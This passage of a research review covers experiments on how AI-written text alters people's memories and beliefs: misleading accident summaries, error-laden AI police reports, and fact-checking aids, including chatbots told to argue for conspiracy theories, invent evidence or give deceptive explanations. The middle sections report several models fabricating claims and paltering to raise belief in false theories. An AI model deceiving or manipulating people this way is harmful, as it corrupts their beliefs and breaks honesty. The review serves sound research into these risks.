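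It is uncertain how much the correct summary helped. In the second experiment of 1978, one group's question mentioned no sign. Comparison with that group suggested that the false detail accounted for about 20 of the 27 points separating accuracy after the correct and misleading questions. The same proportion here would give a loss of 29 points. The misleading summary therefore probably lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 points, which is still a lot for one wrong word. Adding a group that read a summary with no road sign would have given a better estimate.

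TecnoAndroid offers a reason to think that participants had a memory of the sign to lose. They correctly answered 96.6% of control questions about details that the summary didn't mention, such as the time of the accident. This shows that they watched the video and remembered its main features, but not that they remembered the sign. The time of day is probably visible throughout the video, while the sign stands at one corner. When Loftus and colleagues had viewers draw in what they remembered of the slides, only 45% included the correct sign.

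The control questions are more informative about omissions. People remembered the details they covered very well even though the summary had left them out, so there is no sign that omitting a detail made people forget it. That is mildly reassuring, because omissions were the most common fault in the 20 summaries. Someone who read the summary without having seen the video, however, would not learn the omitted details.

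A single detail also can't show how far the effect extends. Psychologists have used stop and yield signs since the 1970s and know that people often misremember them. A sign is easy to overlook, and neither version of it contradicts anything else in the scene. People would probably be much harder to convince that the car never hit anyone. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* points out that the researchers showed automated summaries can distort memory through a known weakness, rather than discovering a new one.

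### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional human transcriber had, but everyone read text from ChatGPT. Among participants who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those who believed an AI had written it named the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person had. The difference was not statistically significant.

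This is weaker evidence than the main result because there were only about 80 misled people for each label. The data are compatible with the AI label changing accuracy by anything from a 12-point drop to an 18-point gain. The experiment rules out nearly full protection from the label, but it would have failed to detect a moderate benefit more often than not.

The content of the label also matters. It told participants only who had written the text, not that AI summaries of such videos are often wrong, let alone that 19 out of 20 had missed the collision. The label alone doesn't show that participants knew about the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine, as Clubic claims. Clubic compares them to the people who oversee high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, who must be aware of that risk. A warning about how often the summaries were wrong might or might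 not have worked better. The alternative label was also fairly reassuring, because readers have little reason to doubt a professional transcriber.

In the accident experiment, neither trust in AI nor regular chatbot use had a detectable connection with how well people resisted the false information about the sign. In the robbery experiment, too, people who trusted the AI more did not have more false memories. But each person in the accident experiment answered only one question about the sign, and someone who guessed had an even chance of appearing to resist the false information. The researchers could therefore have missed a weak connection.

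### A police report with errors in it

The researchers next want to study summaries of police video. Eiger says in The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) that she worries police departments may already be using such summaries without rigorous testing.

Police in the United States use AI to draft reports. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a language model can turn an officer's body camera audio into a draft, and the officer then fills in a few facts and submits the edited version. Courts and lawyers rely on such reports when they decide on pretrial detention or negotiate a plea bargain, often with no other official account of the incident.

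One AI-drafted report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An officer would hardly overlook that. A wrong detail that fits the situation is much easier to miss. (The accident summaries are not a guide to how often this happens with every product, though. Draft One, a system sold by the company Axon, works only from the sound, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails*, so it doesn't have to recognise a collision on video.)

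Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested how errors in a police report affect people who already know what happened. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about the same incident that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and rated how they perceived the incident.

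The false information made people's memory significantly worse and changed how they perceived the incident. These participants had read about the incident, so they had to keep two texts apart, whereas participants in the accident experiment had to distinguish a text from a video. People evidently adopt errors from AI text in both situations. In both experiments, however, the comparison group read an accurate text that could refresh their memory, so the comparison again overstates how much harm the errors themselves did.

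A question about a detail such as a road sign cannot show the effect on perceptions. Misremembering a trivial detail of a violent incident may do no harm. But a report that changes how a reader sees the whole incident can affect what she thinks should happen next, and she may not be able to say which sentence changed her mind.

#### Who believed the report?

The effects were strongest in participants who strongly identified with the police. The 2022 review *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* discusses a similar, earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people watched footage of an arrest and read a report by the arresting officer that didn't match it. According to the review, that work suggests that the misinformation effect helps people maintain their existing beliefs. On this view, people who side with the police are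 more willing to accept a police report that conflicts with what they remember.

In the accident experiment, by contrast, attitudes to AI made no detectable difference. Perhaps readers judge a report by the institution behind it rather than the software that drafted it. If so, people would be more likely to believe an error in an AI-drafted police report because they trust the police. This is only a hypothesis, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

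#### Two safeguards

Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards for readers. One was active error monitoring, in which people look for errors as they review the report, and the other was watching body-camera footage of the incident. In their journal abstract, they describe the safeguards as "largely effective" at reducing the effects on memory and perceptions. Their conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more modestly reports "partial protection" from both. Both descriptions can be true if each safeguard removed much of the effect but not all of it. The researchers don't rank the two safeguards in either description.

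Monitoring for errors also helped readers of error-filled stories, but they had to check every sentence. Asking people simply to review a text may therefore achieve less than telling them to look for mistakes. Axon says officers must review and approve every draft, but an officer can approve a draft without looking for mistakes.

The footage works differently because it gives people the correct information again, so they don't have to notice an error in the text. Participants in this experiment had only read about the incident, so the footage also showed them something new, whereas it would remind an officer who was there of what happened. It may also matter whether people watch the footage before or after they read the report. Wiechert and colleagues found that misleading information had no effect when it came before the event. If that holds for police reports, footage would protect people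 best when they watch it after reading the report, with the correct version fresh in their minds.

### Why did reading have an effect this time?

The 2025 experiment probably found no clear effect of a misleading summary because its sample was small. It had 36 people per group, while the accident experiment had more than 160 for each version of the summary. Even if Spearing and colleagues split their 432 participants equally among six conditions, each group would have had 72 people.

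But group size alone does not explain the difference. With 36 people per group, researchers would have had a better than 95% chance of detecting a gap as large as 83.6% against 44.8%. That chance falls to about 40% if the accurate summary adds nothing to the gap and the misleading one lowers accuracy from 64% to 45%, as in the worked example above. The 2025 experiment had a comparison group that read no further material, and its honest summary did not remind people of the correct version of each false point. Its small groups and stricter comparison together could therefore have hidden an effect of similar size.

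The delay probably made a difference too. In 2025, participants read the summary after only a short distraction, when they could still recall the article well enough to notice that something was new. In the 2026 experiments, they had a day or two to forget the details first. Centrum.cz notes that this fits findings from cognitive psychology that later information has more influence on a memory as time passes. The third 1978 experiment showed the same pattern: misled students did worse when the misleading question came just before the test than when it came right after the slides.

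The larger number of planted errors in 2025 could have weakened an effect or made it easier to detect. The summary of the accident contained one changed detail among 21 sentences, while the 2025 test asked about five false points. A reader who notices one of several errors may start to distrust the rest of the text. But five questions give a more precise score for each person than one, which should have made an effect easier to detect.

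The form of the question probably mattered more. In the 2025 study, participants could answer "unsure" when asked whether a point had appeared in the article. In the accident experiment, people with only a vague memory had to choose between two signs, and the summary had just given them a reason to prefer one. Researchers will record fewer false memories when people can answer "unsure", even if the text has affected their memory just as much.

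Finally, the summary of the accident was hard to skim, because each sentence had its own page, shown for at least one second. That doesn't guarantee careful reading, but it makes it unlikely that people missed the sentence about the sign, and this may have made them more likely to adopt the error. In the experiments with stories, readers who saw the text more slowly reproduced more of its errors, although the 2022 review states that people are more open to the misinformation effect when they are inattentive. A reader has to take in a false detail before she can adopt it, and extra time helps her take it in without necessarily prompting her to check it. Error monitoring gives her a reason to check, which may be why it helped the readers of the police report.

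No one has varied these features one at a time with AI summaries, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The delay would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give one group the misleading summary ten minutes after the video and another group the same summary two days later, and use a version that doesn't mention a sign as a control.

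## Do people also come to believe false claims about the world?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether NASA faked the moon landings has no personal memory of them for the chatbot to distort, but she may well already know that they were real. If she does, and still comes away believing they were faked, either she didn't use what she knew or the chatbot's argument outweighed it. Researchers can compare what she says afterward only with the facts and with what she said beforehand, whereas in the accident experiment they could compare people's answers with a video.

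In most experiments on beliefs about the world, people rate how true a claim seems, see an AI's verdict on it or discuss it with a chatbot, and then rate it again. Researchers can quickly tell from these ratings whether an AI can change people's minds, but it is much harder to tell whether people have adopted a false statement.

### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Participants rated a one-sentence version of their theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot was then randomly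 assigned to argue for or against the theory, and after the conversation the participants rated it again. They sent four or five messages on average, and a typical conversation took five to ten minutes.

In three of the experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so a chatbot that argued for one was usually arguing for a false claim.

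| Experiment and model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

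In the first experiment, the average rating rose from about 55 to nearly 69 when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell to about 43 when it argued against it. The research organisation FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards from that version of GPT-4o. Ordinary GPT-4o still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to, and had much the same effect.

None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. There is still good evidence that the chatbots moved beliefs, because participants were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other, and the two groups ended up almost 26 points apart. The finding that chatbots raise and lower belief equally well is less certain. If ratings had drifted up by three points whatever the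 chatbot argued, its real effects in the first experiment would be about 11 points upwards and 15 downwards.

The averages also don't show that large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. So the chatbot persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory, and persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost completely. Costello and colleagues illustrate the upward effect with a participant who went from 49 to 99 on the aircraft theory, but few people moved that far.

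In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, and frequent AI users changed theirs less. In the robbery experiment, people with more chatbot experience also had fewer false memories, but the analysis found no link between false memories and trust in AI. Both analyses were exploratory, but the conspiracy experiments provide better evidence because they had far more participants.

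### How much of this depends on lying?

In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people using accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theory worked about as well as before. Arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without that instruction.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't do as instructed. In 14.8% of cases it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it, and belief then fell by 14.4 points on average. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to such conversations. But their own figures imply that belief still rose by almost 8 points when the chatbot did argue for the theory, so weaker arguments account for at least half of the drop. (The comparison is between separately recruited groups, and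 participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average, although age had no reliable connection with how far people moved.)

Even a chatbot required to be truthful could raise belief in a false theory. It did so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. Without that requirement, most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were still accurate. The quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Fact-checking such a conversation claim by claim would reveal few errors.

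Results from the newer models in the fourth experiment suggest the same. Of the three models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most and raised it the least. With only three models and about 160 people per model and direction, this could be a coincidence. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a chatbot becomes more persuasive the more it lies.

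A fourth model in that experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had the same permission to invent evidence but argued for the theory in only 21.4% of cases. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in most of the rest. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and participants assigned to hear the case for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, though the other three models, all among the most advanced at the time, didn't resist them.

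Participants showed little sign of noticing when a chatbot misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from the arguments for it. That may be because they had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them. The ratings are reversed in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, and Costello and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

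### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

A chatbot can influence people's beliefs even if they don't argue with it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate 20 true and false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and people could revise their answer. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. A "deceptive" explanation was one that defended the wrong verdict. For example, one false headline reported an event that the US health organisation Planned Parenthood had never announced, and the deceptive explanation supported it with details of a bus tour.

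A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The description of the statistical model suggests that these figures compare people who got a wrong verdict with people who got a correct one. If so, they include the benefit of honest feedback as well as the harm of deceptive feedback, just as the accurate summary accounted for part of the gap in the accident experiment. The two figures for true headlines may also be differences between the effects on true and false headlines, not total effects. In that case, a wrong verdict alone would have lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point, and adding an explanation would have lowered it by about 0.4 more.

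The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, is weaker than it sounds. Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones for true headlines, and 0.29 points further for false headlines. But if someone correctly rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by one point at most, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. If people start out even slightly better than chance, deceptive explanations have more room to move their ratings, and will produce larger changes even if they are no more convincing.

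#### Does it matter whether the reasoning holds up?

Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. One headline was about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand. The explanation supporting it was that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Newsmax could have done both without planning to expand, so the explanation is logically invalid.

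People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (P = 0.02). Roughly half of the explanations were invalid, so a valid one probably added about half a point to the effect of the verdict alone, and an invalid one very little. Some people evidently noticed that the reason didn't support the conclusion, or at least found it less convincing.

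The pattern did not extend to true headlines. If people had seen through bad reasoning there, they should have believed a true headline more after an invalid argument against it than after a valid one. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower after the invalid argument, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps a muddled explanation makes any headline look dubious, whichever side it argues. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This might help against false headlines, but these results don't show that it would protect belief in true ones. It also wouldn't help people detect a valid argument with a false premise.

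#### When people want help with fact-checking

Si and colleagues studied a more practical case, in which people use an AI to check whether something is true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers each judged 20 difficult claims about matters such as how many spacecraft have visited Neptune and how many moons it has. The workers were split into five groups of 16, each with a different kind of help. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

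| Help available | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanations (74% correct) as with the passages (73%), and the explanations took less than half the time to read. The totals were similar because explanations made people more accurate when ChatGPT was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, people would do better with explanations than with passages for any model that is right more than about 70% of the time. Relying on explanations would therefore work better with a more accurate model, though people would still accept most of its remaining mistakes.

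With 16 people per group, the drop from 49% to 35% is statistically borderline. The published averages are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 31 points. The improvement from 35% to 56% when people saw arguments for both sides is more reliable, but they then did 14 points worse on the claims that ChatGPT had got right.

People who resisted a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Readers would have fewer such clues if a model wrote more coherently.

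Newer work mostly agrees with these results. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), which also used a GPT-3.5 model, people moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't following it blindly. Like Si and colleagues' participants, they were more accurate when the model guessed wrong if they saw arguments for both answers, although that analysis was exploratory. The finding is therefore not limited to one small sample.

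A later model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with the model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the model always argued on the last question for the answer the student had not chosen, and 79% switched to it. The rate was 82% when that answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had been least sure about these questions, so about 40% might have switched anyway. The conversations lasted little more than a minute on average.

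The students in this experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, and those with an unreliable assistant came to trust it less. In experiments without that feedback, people didn't come to trust an unreliable assistant less. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

### What does a higher rating mean?

A participant whose rating of a conspiracy theory rises from 55 to 69 may simply have heard arguments she couldn't answer on the spot and concluded that she can't rule the theory out. That is a real change of mind, and a worrying one if a chatbot can produce it in millions of people, but there may be no false statement that she would now repeat.

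The results from the truthful chatbots show that people's belief in a theory can rise without any false statements. In the first two experiments, a chatbot arguing for a theory made about three concrete, checkable false claims per conversation. A participant may have rejected the theory but still believed one of these claims, such as an invented laboratory finding. Costello and colleagues measured belief in the theory but not in the individual claims, so we can't tell from their experiments how many of those claims participants came to believe.

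People may also change their answers out of politeness, since someone who has just spent several minutes with a chatbot that argues for a theory can guess what the researchers hope to see. Danry and colleagues even asked people after every verdict whether they wanted to revise their estimate. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research found little sign of participants trying to please researchers in online experiments. They also point to what people said they would post on social media.

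In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a chatbot had argued for the theory, the proportion rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok. Neither increase was statistically reliable, although both models had moved people's beliefs by more than 20 points. The argument is that participants who were just playing along would have changed their posts as much as their belief ratings.

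This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the assumption that playing along is equally easy in both cases. Moving a slider is anonymous and takes little effort, whereas endorsing a conspiracy theory in public is embarrassing, even in an imaginary post. People who wanted to be agreeable without looking foolish would produce the same pattern. The gap in posting also appeared among participants whose ratings hadn't moved towards the chatbot's side, so what people will say in public depends on more than their private beliefs.

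#### What happened after a correction

Everyone who had heard arguments in favor of a theory got a correction before leaving. The researchers told them that the AI might have used false information and had them confirm that they understood this. A second chatbot with the whole transcript then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. Corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment. The participant whose belief had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

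These beliefs were not hard to correct, at least within minutes and with a chatbot that could target the specific falsehoods. People who read something false at home don't get that help. Politeness is also most likely to affect the final rating, because it is awkward to insist on a belief right after confirming that you have probably been misled.

Belief ended up below its starting point. If the ratings had risen only because people accepted certain false claims, removing those claims should have brought the ratings back to about 55. The extra drop may reflect good arguments from the second chatbot or annoyance at having been deceived. Either way, the slider seems to measure people's overall impression of the case at that moment, which can change twice in fifteen minutes.

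The correction was ethically necessary, but because of it the experiments can't show whether the increase in belief would have lasted until the next day.

### Does it help to know better?

In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, an interview study of how upper secondary students use AI for science, all 21 students said they compare its answers with what they already know. One had caught a chatbot reversing the two stages of photosynthesis. But the interviews can't show how often students believed false answers, because students could only report the errors they noticed.

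In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely than others to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found something similar with chatbot answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people who said they were familiar with the topic were less accurate than others. Overconfidence could explain both results. The headline result could also be due to the order of the questions, because people rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and a convincing explanation may have made them feel that they knew the subject.

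The first experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer, because it recorded what people answered beforehand. Some students had an assistant that was always wrong. When it disagreed with them in the early conversations, they had given a correct answer and been especially sure of it. The assistant talked them out of that answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% of the time in the fourth, after several rounds of feedback. These percentages probably rest on fewer than 20 students each. Across the experiment, the odds of being persuaded were about 11% lower for every additional ten points of initial confidence.

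The researchers deliberately chose questions that people find hard, and the students got 49% of them right, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. Many of their correct and confident answers must have been lucky guesses, so the result doesn't show that the assistant overrode what they knew. Stronger evidence would be the assistant talking them out of a well-known fact, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean.

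These experiments are also unsuitable for studying knowledge neglect, the failure to use what one knows while reading, because they all draw attention to the false claim. Participants have to decide whether a headline is true or which of two answers is right, so they are already checking for errors. Readers of the error-filled stories had no such question in mind, and they later repeated errors even about facts they had known.

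Searches of arXiv and PubMed turn up no experiment that runs the corresponding test for AI text, though one may exist elsewhere. In such a test, people would answer general-knowledge questions and, some time later, read an article by a language model that gets a few of those facts wrong in passing. After a delay, they would answer the questions again, with no mention of the article. A comparison group would read a version that leaves those facts out. The results would show how many people adopt an error and how many of them had first answered correctly.

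A few studies come close to measuring this. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a quiz in which an AI's misinformation conflicts with participants' common knowledge. Participants can use the AI while they answer, so the quiz measures whether they rely on it at the time, not what they believe afterwards.

Danry and colleagues also ran a trivia version of their experiment, described in the preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). In it, 610 people rated trivia statements before and after an AI's verdict. Again, the second rating came straight after the first, and the main results in both versions of the paper concern the headlines. The preprint prints only one of the trivia items and mislabels it. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and presents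 the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so if participants saw the item in that form, the researchers would have counted anyone who learned the correct colour from the AI as deceived.

The result of the missing experiment is hard to predict. The story experiments suggest that prior knowledge would protect readers very little. But people may read a story less critically than an answer to a factual question, because they don't expect fiction to be accurate. They might check a chatbot's article more carefully than a story because it is meant to be factual, or less carefully because they expect it to be right.

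## Is AI text absorbed more readily than human text?

People adopt false details from AI text, but they also adopt them from questionnaires, short stories and police officers. They might adopt them more readily from AI text for two reasons. A language model might write in a way that makes statements easier to take in or harder to doubt, regardless of who readers think wrote them. Readers might also treat a statement differently because they believe a machine wrote it. Researchers study the first possibility by comparing texts that AI and people actually wrote, and the second by giving everyone the same text and varying what they say about its author.

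A fair comparison of AI and human writing is hard to arrange. Both texts should make the same claims, including the same planted errors, at about the same length, and readers should spend about as long on each. Otherwise people might adopt more errors from the AI text simply because it is longer and repeats them. An experiment also needs many texts of each kind, because any two articles may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. The choice of human writers matters too, since readers might absorb more from a model's text than from an anonymous poster's, but less than from a professional's. No known experiment with planted errors meets all these conditions.

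Matching the texts so closely can also remove the advantage an experiment was meant to measure. A model may mislead people mainly by making more claims than a person would in the same time, and equalising the number of claims would eliminate that difference. The experiment would show whether a given falsehood is more believable in an AI's words, but not how many falsehoods people pick up from AI in practice.

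### True and false tweets

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) made an early comparison in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They collected true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and had GPT-3 write others on the same subjects. This gave them 220 tweets, with 55 each of true human, false human, true AI and false AI tweets. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The table shows the share of tweets that people called true or attributed to an AI, converted from the published scores.

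| Tweets | Called true | Attributed to an AI | Average time to judge truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by people | 72% | 33% | 29 seconds |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% | 21 seconds |
| False, by people | 8% | 40% | 23 seconds |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 40% | 20 seconds |

People believed GPT-3's false tweets three percentage points more often than false tweets by Twitter users. The difference is statistically reliable across respondents (P = 0.003), but it is very small given that there were only 55 tweets of each type. If two of GPT-3's false tweets had fooled everyone and the rest had been believed no more often than the human ones, the difference would be about the same.

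The difference for true tweets was four times as large, so readers were more likely to call a tweet true if GPT-3 had written it, but mostly when it *was* true. They judged 87% of GPT-3's tweets correctly, compared with 82% of the human ones. A reader who saw equal numbers of true and false tweets would have been better informed by GPT-3's tweets, despite believing a few more of the false ones.

Respondents could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those written by people. They attributed almost exactly the same share of each to an AI. Differences in belief must therefore have come from the tweets themselves rather than from respondents' attitudes to AI.

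However, the AI and human tweets differed in their claims as well as their wording, and some false claims are more plausible than others. The tweets did cover the same subjects and were about equally long. GPT-3 produced disinformation in only 80 of the 102 cases in which Spitale and colleagues requested it, and they left its failures out of the quiz. The human tweets came from a Twitter search. Real tweets often refer to a conversation or a link that an outsider can't see, which might explain why people took longest over the true human tweets.

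The quiz measured what people believed while they were checking a tweet for errors. It didn't later test what they remembered or would repeat, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people adopt what they read. Earlier work on news articles has the same limitation. Kreps and co-workers found that readers considered AI-written news as credible as human-written news, or more so, according to the summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

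### Learning history from ChatGPT

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested what readers remember and took more care to match the content. In their first experiment, 193 Americans read roughly 500 words about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by University of Washington experts or in a ChatGPT summary. They then all answered the same factual questions.

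Readers of the ChatGPT summary did better than readers of the experts' post by 0.48 standard deviations (P = 0.001), which puts the average summary reader ahead of about 68% of the post's readers. Because the sample was small, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations.

The set-up gave ChatGPT an advantage. The researchers first had it write five questions that the experts' post answered. In a new session, they gave it those questions with the answers and asked for a summary that would enable readers to answer them. Both texts therefore contained the answers, but the experts had written theirs without knowing the questions. Karell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a best case for AI, though they checked that ChatGPT hadn't just put all the answers at the beginning.

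The second experiment avoided most of this problem. About 1,900 people read about the strike and about the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front, which began in 1968 and led to ethnic studies departments at many American universities. This time the human texts were Wikipedia articles. The researchers edited them to match the AI summaries in length and chose questions that every version answered. Readers of ChatGPT's ordinary summaries again scored higher, by the same 0.48 standard deviations. Readers of summaries that the researchers had told ChatGPT to slant conservative or liberal also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers.

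Two results of the same size, with different questions and different human writers, are unlikely to be a fluke. It is less certain that they apply to AI and human writing in general, because the studies used only three human texts, and editing an encyclopedia article to a set length may make it read less well. Readers also set their own pace, although the researchers excluded anyone who finished a text in under 30 seconds.

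Karell and colleagues tested only true facts, and their participants answered the questions straight after reading. If people remember true statements better from AI summaries, they may well remember false ones better too, because a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell true from false. But remembering a statement doesn't mean believing it, and a clearer text might also make errors easier to spot, since people were better at judging GPT-3's tweets than human ones. A study could test whether false statements are remembered better by putting the same wrong number of strikers into both the AI and the human text and asking readers about it a week later.

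### Money for misleading people

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did test falsehoods. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers, which gave them a financial reason to resist false claims. Of these participants, 180 took the quiz alone, 354 could chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and 354 could chat with another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful.

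People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table shows what happened to the others.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% correct (+7.8 points) | 62.4% correct (−7.8 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% correct (+12.2 points) | 55.1% correct (−15.1 points) |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered quiz-takers' accuracy about twice as much as those of paid humans. Quiz-takers chose the wrong answer their partner was pushing 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human, a difference of 10.3 points. Measured by accuracy, the difference was 7.3 points. The two measures should agree because each question had only two answers, so the safest estimate of Claude's advantage is seven to ten points.

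The losses in accuracy look bigger than the gains partly because about 70% of answers would have been right anyway, so only 30% could improve. Assuming nobody moved in the opposite direction from the argument, Claude changed about 22% of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones, and corrected about 41% of those that would have been wrong. For the human persuaders, the figures are 11% and 26%. By this measure, both Claude and the human persuaders led people towards the truth more easily than away from it.

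In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, misleading arguments reduced accuracy by 17.5 points compared with people who took the quiz alone. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first experiment had (34.7% against 28.2% on the question types used in both), but it was not reliably better at leading them to the right answer. This comparison is weaker because DeepSeek and the human persuaders were tested in separate experiments.

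Liu and colleagues' comparison comes closest of those between AI and people to measuring adoption. Participants lost money by giving false answers to factual questions, so they were probably not just being polite. But a participant who had no idea which answer was right may have followed her partner's suggestion without believing it. The researchers did not ask the questions again later, which might have shown whether participants had come to believe the answers or were only guessing.

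Claude also wrote much more than the human persuaders, averaging 70 words per question to their 14. The comparison is therefore partly between a paragraph of argument and a short remark, and human persuaders who wrote a paragraph might have been more persuasive.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about four by the tenth. The decline was clear when Claude argued for wrong answers, but not when it argued for right ones. After quiz-takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest people who catch an AI in an error become warier of it, at least for the next few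 minutes.

### What persuasion research can add

Much of the research comparing AI and human communicators measures changes in opinion, and its results conflict. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), some experiments found AI messages at least as persuasive as human ones, while others found them less persuasive. Differences in context, such as the subject, explain much of the disagreement. More recent systems have been tested against more skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

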